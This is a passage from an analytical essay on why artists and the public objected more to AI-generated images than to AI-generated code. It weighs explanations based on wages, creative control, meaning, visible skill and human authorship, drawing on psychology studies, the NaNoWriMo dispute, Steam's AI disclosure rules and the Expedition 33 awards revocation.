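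The effect on programmers depends on their experience. Autor and Thompson expect an assistant such as Copilot to spare senior engineers from writing repetitive code and looking up syntax, leaving more time for design, so their pay should rise. Junior engineers are in the same position as illustrators, because writing simple working code was the main skill they had to sell. Autor and Thompson thought that entry-level pay would fall but that jobs might increase as less technical people entered the field. At the large firms Raymond and Dillon studied, however, hiring of junior software engineers fell.

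If this is right, the programmers with the most influence over their profession's opinion were the ones who stood to gain, which may partly explain why programmers seemed so contented to outsiders. However, the argument concerns wages, which adjust over years, and artists protested within months of the tools' release. Any economic motive in December 2022 must have been largely fear of future losses.

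### Suggestions in an editor, finished pictures from a prompt

A tool can take away control over the work as well as pay. Early code assistants worked inside the programmer's own file, so the programmer kept writing and revising. Early image generators delivered a finished picture, and an artist who disliked the left hand could not easily redraw it because there was no underlying sketch to edit.

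Walker's *Developer Vs Artist Ai* attributes the difference to who made the tools and for whom. In Walker's account, programmers built coding tools for themselves, starting with better autocomplete, and then built image tools that let other programmers make art. Walker says artists do like content-aware fill, a Photoshop feature that fills a gap to match its surroundings, which helps a person who is still working on the picture. Walker admits to having done no research for the post and invites objections. One is that image tools that repaint part of a picture already existed. Walker had seen them but thought they were hard to find and set up. Most artists probably first encountered tools that generate a whole picture from a text prompt.

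Programmers didn't necessarily have more say over whether to use AI. Large companies stop employees from installing unapproved software, and according to Raymond and Dillon their legal, security and purchasing departments decide on tools such as Copilot. A freelance illustrator can refuse to use an image generator but can't stop a client from using one. Programmers did keep control over the work itself, since they still decided what went into the program.

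Programmers now have less control over the work. Demirer and colleagues distinguish early autocomplete from agents that write code alongside the developer and from newer agents that finish a task alone. A programmer who uses the newest kind usually receives a pull request, a finished set of changes to approve or reject. Agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Many programmers are therefore closer to the position of a client judging a finished picture. If control explains the original difference in reactions, programmers who enjoy writing code should like agents much less than they liked autocomplete.

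### A job that loses its meaning

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own contribution makes. Once a machine can do the task, the product is just as useful but the worker's contribution matters less, even if the worker keeps the same job and salary and the employer never uses the machine.

The loss of satisfaction can then lead to the worker's replacement. Suppose an illustrator accepts $30 an hour for work that would otherwise have to pay $40, because the satisfaction of doing it is worth $10 an hour. A machine could do the same work for $35, so the client keeps the illustrator. Then the machine's maker demonstrates it in public, and the value of the satisfaction falls to $2. The illustrator now wants $38, so the machine is cheaper, even though it hasn't improved. If the wage can't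 rise, the worker bears the loss, unless it is large enough that leaving would be better.

A machine's maker can profit from a demonstration that makes people feel replaceable. Gans calls this a "meaning externality" because the harm falls on others. In his model, developers also have a reason to target work that people find meaningful and accept lower pay to do. Illustration seems a likely example, although the pay gap between artists and programmers doesn't show that artists gave up money for satisfaction. An AI picture near the top of ArtStation's trending page was roughly this kind of demonstration, made in public where both illustrators and the art directors who might hire them could see it.

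This model is theoretical and includes no measurements of illustrators, but some survey evidence supports its starting point. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks that they knew well. The tasks that AI was more likely to affect scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less affected ones involved more contact with other people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the jobs rated easiest to automate in Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates were the less satisfying ones, but that this pattern had disappeared in estimates from 2023.

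This reasoning applies to both trades. Many programmers also enjoy the craft, so Copilot should have made their work somewhat less meaningful too. The effect may have been smaller because early suggestions were short and often wrong, which left the programmer's own contribution fairly obvious.

### The 2022 forecast that artists would go first

Four weeks before the ArtStation protest, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), which forecast that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers. Appenzeller and colleagues reasoned that code tolerates less error than art. A single mistake may crash a program or let an attacker in, so somebody has to check generated code, which they thought took nearly as much effort as writing it. They cited a study in which 40% of AI-written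 code for security-sensitive tasks had vulnerabilities. They estimated that Copilot at best doubled a programmer's output, no more than earlier improvements in programming languages had.

Pictures rarely have to be correct in this sense. A user could ask for a dozen and pick one in under a minute. Appenzeller and colleagues estimated that the computing for one image cost a tenth of a cent, while an hour of a person's time cost at least $10, or 10,000 times as much. They trained a model on 70 drawings by Yoko Li, a cartoonist and co-author, who found that it produced more ideas than she had thought of. She was an investment partner at the firm, so unlike most illustrators she did not depend on commissions.

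The firm that made the forecast invests in technology companies, and at the end of the article it tells founders that generative AI is "strictly a positive tool" for them. According to a notice at the foot of the page, some of the information may come from companies the firm's funds own. The firm therefore had reason to present the replacement of artists as near and good for business, though that does not make its argument wrong.

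The reasoning about pictures has held up, except that some pictures do have to meet a strict standard, and the people who make them were better protected. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga art, after the launch of an image generator. Among artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators posted significantly less, but comic artists were less affected because the panels of a comic have to match in style.

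The low opinion of coding tools has not lasted. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The need for correctness helps automation as well as hindering it. An agent can test a program and try again if it fails, but there is no such test for a book cover. Ranjit and colleagues list outputs that can be checked against rules or tests as one feature of work that AI is likely to affect, which is nearly the opposite of what the investors assumed.

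Programmers had better reason to expect that people would still have to check the code. Google's engineers still approve the code that AI writes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents created a bottleneck in code review, with reviews taking longer and more changes needing correction. Companies still need people who can tell whether a program is right, and that has so far protected experienced programmers better than the difficulty of writing code did. Illustrators have less of this protection because their clients have always judged the pictures themselves.

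### Objectors with no income at stake

The economic view is about how AI affects professions, but some people who object to AI images don't work in the affected ones. The *Terraria* fans who complained about an AI-designed shirt were not competing for the commission. They had liked the shirt enough to buy it and had accepted the price. Some of them may have been defending artists' livelihoods, as an economist could argue, but customers usually welcome cheaper ways of making things, and they rarely ask for refunds because a company used a code assistant to build its online shop.

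## The view that people value skills that look rare and hard

The *Terraria* fans who complained had lost no income, but some of them may have felt cheated because they had thought a person drew the shirt. On this view, people enjoy a picture partly for the skill they believe it took to make, and they lose that part of the enjoyment when they learn that a machine made it in seconds. AI-generated text disappoints them less because most people believe they can write, and code hardly disappoints them at all because most people never look at it.

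A fair deal over training data and jobs would not remove this objection. If a company trained an image model only on licensed pictures and paid every illustrator a pension, the model would still produce pictures without anyone needing to draw well. So this view fits the *Terraria* contract ban better than the consent view does, because the ban also covers licensed tools.

### Judging a work by the hours behind it

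The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) tested it in *The Effort Heuristic* by showing people the same objects and varying only how long they were told each one took.

In the first experiment, people read a poem, rated it and guessed what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those who believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it gave it better ratings and a higher price than those who believed it had taken 4 hours. In the second, people saw two paintings by the same artist, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half heard that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

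The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. People rated the last piece more highly if they were told that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15. Half of them saw a sharp image of it and half a blurry one. The number of hours affected ratings more among those who saw the blurry image, who had less other information to judge by.

The armour result suggests why pictures and code might draw different reactions. People rely most on effort as a sign of quality when they can't easily judge quality directly. They can test an app but not a picture, so learning that a machine did the work should lower their opinion of the picture more. The same should be true of a poem compared with a memo, which is easier to test.

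According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Ziano and colleagues reran the first two experiments in 2023. The painting result held up, but the poem result did not, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. The original experiments differed in design as well as medium, so this doesn't establish that people count hours for pictures but not for writing, which would fit this view. Readers of the poem heard one figure, while people looking at the paintings heard two, 4 hours and 26 hours, which made the comparison hard to miss.

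People don't always treat effort as a sign of quality. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group judged work to be better when it took more effort. For amateur work the effect can reverse. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, undergraduates rated 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity, and gave lower ratings to drawings they thought had taken a lot of effort. Perhaps they assumed that someone who needed great effort for a doodle wasn't very good at drawing.

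Generative models produce polished work with little effort, and *Dream machine* (2026), on AI and the creative economy, argues that they have broken the link between quality and effort. People had good reason to rely on that link. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that paintings and books that took a long time are usually better, other things being equal. In *Humans versus AI*, viewers gave pictures lower scores for effort and time when they were labelled AI-made, so they seem to assume that AI-made pictures take less work.

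In *Struggle Premium* (2026), Sultana, Islam and colleagues asked 70 people, mostly students, about signs of effort in creative work. Nearly three-quarters said they would pay more for human-made work, and about half agreed that a perfect result feels less meaningful without a visible process. Respondents most often picked a video of the work being made as a sign of effort. The survey had no control group or real purchases, so it can't show that visible effort raises what people actually pay.

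People can rate something lower without protesting against it. They may think less of instant coffee than of fresh coffee, for example, without wanting it banned. To explain anger, the view must also assume that people consider some skills so special that an easily made substitute is an affront.

### Skills that everyone has and skills that look like gifts

A reader commenting on Romero's essay in The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that one reason artists were angrier than writers is that people see writing as an accessible skill, one they already have or could easily learn. The reader argued that writing feels mundane because everyone does it every day, even though few people are great authors. Most people don't consider themselves artists, so on this view a model that lets anyone make endless pictures destroys an exclusivity that writing never had.

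The psychologist Chamberlain notes in *Drawing as a Window onto Expertise* that nearly all children draw, but few adults do it expertly. In a 2012 interview with Daily News, Chamberlain attributed this mostly to lack of practice, and also to early failures that discourage people from continuing. So a typical adult has tried to draw and remembers giving up, which may be why a good drawing impresses them. Fewer people have given up writing, because school and work made them continue.

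Someone who gave up learning a skill may conclude that the people who carried on had a gift. In *Monetizing the Sacred or Getting Your Due*, a study of how customers judge entrepreneurs, Mbaraonye argues that we often associate art with inborn talent, and examines how people react when someone sells that talent. In one experiment, 447 Americans read about an independent musician offered a deal by a major record label. In another, 364 read about a local guitar maker with an offer from the world's largest guitar manufacturer. Participants felt moral outrage when the maker accepted, which made them less willing to keep supporting the maker. They were less outraged if they had read that the maker succeeded through hard work rather than a gift.

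Mbaraonye argues that people treat a natural gift as sacred and object when someone exchanges it for something as ordinary as money. This could explain some of the moral anger over AI art, since image companies sell subscriptions to what used to look like a gift. But the experiments tested reactions to people who sold out, using music and guitars, and did not cover machines or pictures. The results also fit awkwardly with the arguments of the ArtStation protesters, who talked about labour and data. If Mbaraonye is right, artists who stress how hard they worked make themselves look more deserving but their skill less sacred.

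It isn't clear that the public sees artistic ability as especially inborn. In *Free Will, Determinism, and Intuitive Judgments About the Heritability of Behavior*, Willoughby, Love and colleagues (2018) asked 1,041 American adults to rate how much genes and environment explain differences between people in 21 traits, from 1 (only environment) to 5 (only genes). Eye colour averaged 4.65 and political beliefs 1.70. Musical talent averaged 2.91, slightly on the environment side, while athleticism averaged 3.20 and intelligence 3.34. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if people thought of art as a gift and intellectual work as something anyone can learn. Answers varied more for musical talent than for any other trait except sexual orientation, so some people probably believe strongly that musical talent is inborn. The survey did not ask about drawing, writing or programming.

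Some people think of programming as a gift too. *Ten quick tips for teaching programming* argues against the "geek gene", the belief that some people are born programmers and others will never get it. As evidence for the belief, teachers often cite exam grades that seem to fall into two humps. Patitsas and colleagues checked the grades in introductory computing courses at a large university and found more than one hump in only 5.8% of the distributions. Computer science teachers were also more likely to see two humps when they believed the grades came from a programming class. AI code has not provoked a reaction like the one to AI pictures, so belief in a gift is probably not enough to cause outrage.

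Esteem is harder to measure than belief in talent. Programmers' higher pay shows that employers value programming, but the view depends less on the price of the work than on the kind of admiration that draws crowds to see paintings in museums. Well-written programs rarely get that kind of admiration.

### Who loses standing and who gains it

The view predicts that when a machine makes a rare skill available to everyone, people who already have the skill will lose standing because others will admire it less. But people who lack the skill should be pleased, because they can now have something that used to be out of reach.

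The losses show up in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey in which artists commonly described demoralisation, disrespect and fear. One illustrator said that people online now look at art more to work out whether AI made it than to enjoy it. If so, even artists who have never used an image generator lose credit, because viewers no longer take a polished picture as proof that its maker can draw. Artists can film themselves working, as the answers to Sultana and colleagues suggest, but that also takes time. Some of the surveyed artists had also lost jobs or expected to, so it is hard to tell how much of the distress is about status.

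Others claim that image generators democratise art. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) describes both the excitement about tools that a broader audience can use and artists' doubts. The claim is most persuasive for people whom practice can't help. Advice to draw more is no use to someone who can't control a pencil, and little use to someone who works two jobs, so their choice is between a generated picture and no picture.

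However, the tools don't serve every newcomer equally well. The same paper cites research by Taylor and colleagues on queer artists, who struggled with image models because of their built-in norms, such as relentless positivity and hostility to sexual themes. It also mentions evidence that AI can erode the skills of junior artists, so a beginner may produce pictures without ever learning to make them unaided.

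People admire what few can do, so someone who prompts an impressive portrait gets the portrait but little of the admiration a painter would have received. Most of the standing that artists lose disappears instead of passing to people who use AI. Their gains are often modest. One commenter on Romero's essay illustrated a blog with AI pictures and thought they were generally bad, but was content because the pictures got the point across.

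The gains are small and spread over many people, while the losses fall on a few who have spent years on the skill and so have much more reason to speak up. If this is right, we should expect loud protest from artists and mild approval from everyone else, and the anger would look universal on a site full of artists.

### The dispute at NaNoWriMo

Writers also argued over access in 2024. The nonprofit NaNoWriMo (National Novel Writing Month) encouraged people to draft a novel in a month. In 2023 it had told writers they were welcome to use ChatGPT for help, but that having it write the entire novel would "defeat the purpose of the challenge", according to The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*. Around the start of September 2024, it published a new position, saying it would neither support nor condemn AI but that condemning AI categorically had "classist and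 ableist undertones", as quoted by 404 Media.

File 770 (2024), a science fiction news site, reproduced the organisation's reasons. The organisation argued that some writers can't afford to pay people for feedback, and that others can't see the problems in their own text without help because they have disabilities or limited command of the language they write in. It also argued that publishers offer fewer contracts to writers from underrepresented minorities, who then have to self-publish and bear the costs.

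Four members of NaNoWriMo's writers' board immediately resigned over its statement on AI, by The Week's count. They included the fantasy writer Cass Morris, who called generative AI "plagiarism machines" in Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024). NaNoWriMo softened the wording and added a paragraph admitting that some AI companies harm writers. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman thought the statement had focused far more on anti-AI sentiment among writers than on being neutral.

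Some of the strongest objections to NaNoWriMo's AI statement came on behalf of disabled people, whom it claimed to defend. Disabled writers criticised its implication that they need AI, Dataconomy (2024) reported. In a post quoted in Winter Is Coming's *NaNoWriMo faces backlash and resignations over controversial AI policy statement*, the novelist C.L. Polk argued that NaNoWriMo was in effect saying disabled people lack the ability to make art. Polk suspected a financial motive because one of NaNoWriMo's sponsors was the writing software ProWritingAid, which had added AI features, according to File 770.

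Polk identifies a real problem with the access argument. If people admire a skill, telling a group that it needs a machine to exercise that skill lowers the group's standing. Some disabled writers may still benefit. The best-known objectors were published authors who already had the skill, and a dyslexic beginner who found a chatbot useful would have had little reason to join the argument in public. The statement's point about money also holds despite the insult, since human editors are expensive.

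The episode is awkward for the idea that people are calmer about AI-generated text because writing is an accessible skill. It was about text, and it ended in resignations. A defender can reply that everyone writes but few people finish a novel, so fiction is a rare skill within a common one. This seems a fair answer, but it narrows the view. Only everyday writing now ranks below illustration, and there is no clear reason for a novelist to be calmer than an illustrator.

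People joined NaNoWriMo to write a novel themselves, not because the world needed more novels, so a tool that saved them the effort took away their reason for joining.

### Hard work that few people see

Difficulty alone doesn't explain how the public reacts to AI-generated work. Most people find programming hard and would never claim they could do it, yet Copilot didn't upset the public more than ChatGPT did. The obvious reason is that people outside the trade never see the skill in programming, so they don't miss it. Someone using a banking app sees whether the payment went through, but not whether the code behind it is well written.

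So on this view, people value a skill only if they think it is beyond them and can see it in the result. These conditions lead to the following predictions about the public.

| Work that AI does | Do most people think they could do it? | Can they see the skill? | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed illustration | No | Yes, at a glance | Strong, both for and against |
| An everyday email | Yes | There is little to see | Weak |
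| A novel | Not well enough to publish | Yes, after hours of reading | Moderate and slower |
| A computer program | No | No | Weak |

If this view is right, reactions should also differ within each kind of work. An AI-made button icon should bother people less than an AI-made imitation of an oil painting, though both may replace a designer. AI-written code should draw more objections when people are watching, as at a programming contest. The reaction to pictures should also weaken with time, because viewers who have seen thousands of polished AI images will stop assuming that polish takes skill. If people instead object to copying without consent, there is no reason to expect their reaction to weaken, since the companies still would not have asked.

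Programmers' reaction is harder for this view to explain. They read each other's code and can see the skill in it, so on this view they should have reacted much as illustrators did. The best explanation is that early code assistants mainly helped people who could already program, so the skill stayed as rare as before. Some programmers may also not care much about the status that comes with the skill. One commenter on Romero's essay, who wrote code for a living and hated the industry, begged for a bot to take the job.

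That answer fails once people who can't program can get working software by asking an agent. Programmers should then lose standing as illustrators did in 2022. The skill view, unlike the economic view, predicts that even senior programmers with secure, well-paid jobs who are free to ignore the tools will resent agents. If those programmers are content, that would be strong evidence against the skill view.

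### Whether skill still counts when the machine draws

All of this assumes that image generators make drawing skill nearly irrelevant. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* with 50 professional artists and 49 people who had no work experience in visual art. The researchers recruited the artists, who had been active for 22 years on average, from their own networks. They found the laypeople through an online panel and matched them to the artists on education and whether English was their first language.

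Participants did eight rounds on a website, each with a different reference picture and two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image model, then produced four pictures, and they chose the one that suited the task best. In the first four rounds, the task was to copy the reference picture as closely as possible. In the other four, it was to make a picture as different from the reference as possible. This was difficult because the researchers had fixed the opening words of the prompt to describe the original subject.

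The researchers scored the results with CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two pictures match exactly. A typical artist's copy scored around 0.9, and laypeople's copies scored 0.03 lower. In the creative task, where a lower score was better, the artists again did slightly better, scoring 0.02 lower than laypeople. These differences held after the researchers allowed for people's previous experience with AI. The artists also made the best picture in each task. They were no better at choosing among the four pictures, but the four were usually so alike that the choice made little difference.

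Only a little of the artists' skill carried over to prompting. Whether a prompt came from an artist or a layperson explained about 3% of the variation in the copying task and about 1% in the creative task. If both groups had drawn in pencil, anyone could presumably have seen the difference between people with 22 years of practice and people with none. For the skill view, the size of the gap matters more than its existence, because viewers can only admire a difference they can see.

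The researchers also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, which wrote prompts for the same image model. On average, it matched the artists in the copying task and beat them in the creative task by 0.05, which was more than the artists' lead over laypeople. Humans still made the best pictures, and the artists' pictures were more varied than those from GPT-4o's prompts. But if a language model can describe a picture in words about as well as a professional artist, then the one skill the task left to people isn't rare either.

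The experiment probably understates what artists can add. They had 30 words and two minutes, and they could not repaint a face or start from a sketch, as professionals using such a tool might. The creative task also rewarded pictures for being different, regardless of quality, so an artist's taste mattered little.

Afterwards the participants commented on AI, and 27 of the laypeople were positive about it, compared with 9 of the artists. We would expect this split if AI lowers artists' standing and benefits laypeople. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it, because the artists had used generative AI more than the laypeople had. But the artists could as easily have been worried about commissions or angry about training data, and their comments, a few lines each, are too short to show which of these motives they had.

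## The view that art needs a human author and code does not

In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote prompts about as well as professional artists did. This should trouble people who admire pictures for their skill, but it need not trouble those who look at pictures to learn what another person saw or felt, because a machine that draws better than everyone is still not a person telling them something. On this view, people object to AI pictures because no person meant anything by them, but accept AI code because a program only has to work.

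This view depends on a distinction between expressive work, which people value as what a person had to say, and functional work, which they value for what it does. A painting, a love letter and a eulogy are expressive, while a payroll program is functional. The distinction does not depend on the medium, since a wiring diagram is a picture but is functional.

The programmer Eduardo Zepeda argues in *AI-generated Art and AI-generated code are treated differently* that code gives a computer instructions for a definite purpose, whereas art communicates directly and emotionally, so people may see AI-generated art as a threat to something purely human. Zepeda also noticed that programmers who resist AI tend to complain about flaws in the code rather than the ethics of the training.

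An AI picture would still have no author even if artists were paid for the use of their work as training data, their jobs were protected, and computers ran for a year to make it. A clumsy love letter has an author but takes no rare skill, and few people would swap it for a better one by a stranger.

### Why people pay more for an original

People cared about authors long before generative models existed. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937, and its value collapsed when it turned out that Han van Meegeren had forged it, although the painting had not changed. To investigate why, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments for *Art and authenticity* (2012), in which people read invented stories about an original and its duplicate.

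*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor worked by hand rather than with machinery, but the method mattered far less for the furniture.

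Newman and Bloom concluded that people value both the creative act and the artist's physical contact with the work. Physical contact can't explain much of the reaction to AI images, because digital illustrators don't physically touch their work either. The creative act might explain more, since someone who types a prompt does less of the creative work.

Calling something art changes how people think about it. In an experiment described by the National Arts Program, Newman and colleagues told some students that an object was a tool and others that it was a sculpture. Students told it was a tool overwhelmingly accepted an exact duplicate as the same object, but those told it was a sculpture did not. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* reports that Newman, Bartels and Smith found that people think about artworks more as they think about people than as they think about most objects.

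### Glasses, watches and vases

An AI picture is not usually a copy of one original, so the research on duplicates applies to it only indirectly. *The Mind in the Object* (Kreuzbauer, King and Basu, 2015) is more relevant because it included a design algorithm. American adults were given descriptions of objects and rated each object's value from 1 to 9. The descriptions stressed different features, and the pieces in a series either varied or were identical. Kreuzbauer and colleagues reasoned that each piece in a varied series holds a separate expression of its maker, and that this link is lost when a process makes the pieces identical.

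| Object and what the description stressed | Pieces vary | Pieces identical |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass, shape | 6.87 | 5.82 |
| Wine glass, durability | 5.97 | 6.79 |
| Watch, cultural symbols | 7.15 | 5.77 |
| Watch, pretty pattern with no meaning | 6.37 | 5.96 |
| Watch, accuracy | 6.81 | 6.34 |
| Vase by a named designer | 7.33 | 6.59 |
| Vase by a "creativity algorithm" | 5.71 | 6.28 |

For watches, standardising a pattern of cultural symbols that each watchmaker had rendered in their own way lowered the score by 1.4 points. The loss was small enough to be chance when the pattern was only decorative, as it was for accuracy. So a maker's individual touch seems to add value to an object that carries a meaning, but not to one that is only decorative.

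In the vase experiment, ten different designs by a human designer scored 1.6 points higher than ten different designs by an algorithm, although people doubted that they could tell the two apart. When all ten vases had the same design, who had created it made no reliable difference. Kreuzbauer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary mass-market vases and found no effect of either who designed them or whether the designs varied. This seriously limits the view, because most of the pictures people see are cheap and exist in many copies.

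### The same skull on the wall and in the lesson

Marketing researchers Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni tested the distinction more neatly in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, by keeping the picture the same and changing only its purpose. They asked 322 people to imagine being a doctor who wanted a printed poster of a skull. Half were to imagine wanting it to decorate the office, and half to explain anatomy to patients.

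Everyone saw the same two posters side by side. The researchers told some people that a human designer had made the right-hand poster and an algorithm the left-hand one, and told others the reverse. People then rated which they would buy, from 1 (the left) to 7 (the right). Among those decorating the office, the right-hand poster scored 4.39 when attributed to the human and 2.31 when attributed to the algorithm. Among those teaching patients, it scored 4.30 and 3.25. Attributing the poster to the human thus raised its score by about two points for decoration and about one for teaching. A second version, with 402 people and a drawing robot in place of the algorithm, gave almost the same result.

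The other experiments involved things less like pictures. On a scale from 1 (prefer a robot) to 6 (prefer a human), 144 students averaged 5.03 when they imagined getting a tattoo and 4.03 when they imagined having one removed. In an experiment on eyeglasses, 201 people preferred a human to make the frame (4.47) but were close to indifferent about the lenses (3.69).

Granulo and colleagues explain the preference for human-made things by a desire for uniqueness. People want a tattoo or a frame to be unlike anyone else's, and they associate machines with sameness. If that is right, image generators should eventually satisfy them, since the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Kreuzbauer and colleagues reject this explanation, and their results with vases support their view, because the algorithm's ten different designs had the lowest score. That would mean variety won't make people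 like AI pictures more.

The skull experiment also shows that a practical purpose halves the preference for human work without removing it. None of the experiments asked people to judge a program. Lenses are the nearest thing to code, since the wearer cares only whether they work, so the idea that people would be as indifferent to who wrote their software is an assumption. The experiments also measured what people would rather buy, and someone can prefer a human's poster without being angry about a machine-made one. Even so, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni think generative AI is a reason to revisit the research.

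### Artists and scientists who behave badly

People also hold an artist's personal misconduct against the art more than they hold a scientist's misconduct against the science. Joseph Siev and Jacob Teeny studied this in *Personal Misconduct Elicits Harsher Professional Consequences for Artists (vs. Scientists)*, using university records and three preregistered experiments with 2,594 people.

Kellogg Insight's *Why Artists Are Punished More Harshly Than Scientists for the Same Misconduct* (2024) describes an experiment in which 567 people read a news article about a professor's sexual misconduct. The professor was a prominent artist in one version and a prominent scientist in the other, and all other details were identical. People who read about the artist more strongly supported boycotting his work, removing his books from shops and keeping him off campuses. They also said the news had changed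 their opinion of his work more. The difference remained after Siev and Teeny controlled for how much people valued each man's work, so it was not because people thought science more valuable.

The records covered 619 investigations of American academics over four decades. One group of volunteers rated each field from 1 (art) to 7 (science), and another rated how severe each punishment was. Academics in more artistic fields had received harsher punishments. Universities may have had other reasons for this, but the experiments had similar results. In the last experiment, people read about a tennis coach who had cheated the government and his co-investors out of money. They wanted harsher professional consequences for him if the article credited him with "artistic intuition" than if it described his approach as scientific.

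In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Siev and Teeny argue that people see art as an extension of its maker but see science as impersonal, since gravity works the same way however Isaac Newton treated people. If so, people would plausibly object more to an artwork without a human maker than to a program without one. This inference goes beyond their research, which looked at makers who had behaved badly. Siev and Teeny also warn that their results describe fairly educated Americans and might not hold elsewhere.

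### What game developers must tell players

Computer games combine art, writing and code, so a shop that wants to tell customers about AI use has to decide which of these its disclosure should cover. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, has required developers to describe their use of generative AI, and it shows much of that description on the game's page.

Valve's *Content Survey* originally covered code. Valve asked developers about any content "(art/code/sound/etc)" they had created with the help of AI tools. In January 2026 it rewrote the form to explain that many development environments have AI built in and that efficiency gains from such tools are not its focus. Valve now asks about content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". GosuGamers quotes the form's examples as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translating a game for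 other countries).

| Use of AI | Must developers disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Art, sound or writing in the finished game | Yes |
| Images or text on the shop page or in advertising | Yes |
| Pictures, speech or text that the game generates during play | Yes, with an account of the safeguards against illegal content |
| Tools that save time behind the scenes | No |

Valve does not name code assistants among the exempt tools. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* says the exemption "presumably" includes them, and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* gives the same interpretation. That seems right, since the old list of content to disclose included code and the new one does not.

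Valve requires developers to disclose AI-generated text that players read as well as art that they see, as we would expect if people care about expression in any medium. However, developers must also disclose an AI-made button icon or an AI-translated menu, which express very little. Valve's rule seems to cover whatever players encounter, whether or not anybody meant to express something with it. Zepeda considers a similar explanation, that nobody protests against AI code because nobody sees it. But he adds that people can see an AI-built website and still don't react as they do to AI art, because they don't usually think of a website as somebody's expression.

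Not everyone in the industry agrees with Valve. In a survey of 826 games workers, reported in PC Gamer's *9/10 game devs think generative AI use should be more fully disclosed*, 48.7% disagreed with limiting disclosure to what players consume and 32.1% agreed. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, wants no label at all. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, quotes him calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a game to succeed.

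About half of the games released on Steam in October 2026 carried an AI disclosure label, up from 1.7% when the rule began, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Valve's reviewers now check before release whether developers have disclosed AI use properly.

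### The prizes that Expedition 33 lost

The best-known dispute over AI in a game was about a few images. On 18 December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, Game of the Year and best debut. That weekend the organisers withdrew both awards and gave them to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed* respectively.

Players had noticed the pictures soon after the game came out in April. The A.V. Club describes a pillar covered in posters with generated words and images. Sandfall replaced the pictures within five days, according to GamesBeat, and said it had used AI for temporary textures early in development. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reports that the studio agreed when it entered the game that it had used no generative AI, then confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had. So the organisers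 were holding the studio to its declaration as well as expressing their dislike of generative AI.

The Indie Game Awards' rule was stricter than Valve's. A game is ineligible if its makers used generative AI at any stage, according to Tech World BD's *Indie Game Awards revoke Expedition 33 top prizes* (2025). The rule covers code assistants as well as image generators, but Sandfall lost its prizes over images.

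Earlier disputes were similar. PC Gamer's 2024 article *31% of game developers already use generative AI* reports that AI causes most controversy in art, writing and voices, which players experience directly. Critics attacked *The Finals* for its AI voice lines and *Foamstars* for using Midjourney, though the developer of *Foamstars* said 0.01% of its assets were made with AI. In the survey the article covers, developers were mostly interested in using AI to help with code and make content faster.

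These cases show that AI art gets developers into trouble, but not that players would forgive AI code. Players can spot a strange poster but not a function that Copilot wrote, so they rarely have any AI code to complain about. The cases also fit the authorship view less well than they seem to. A placeholder poster on a pillar is about as close to a background image as a game gets, so on that view it should have bothered people very little. A defender could reply that players take the whole game as its makers' work, so any generated part spoils it, but the reaction to the 2026 remake of *Tomb Raider* is hard to explain that way. TagTeam's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes the uproar when the remake's developers disclosed some use of AI, although they called the finished content "human-crafted". Those who objected seem to have disliked the use of AI itself, wherever it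 occurred.

### Condolences, speeches and wallpaper

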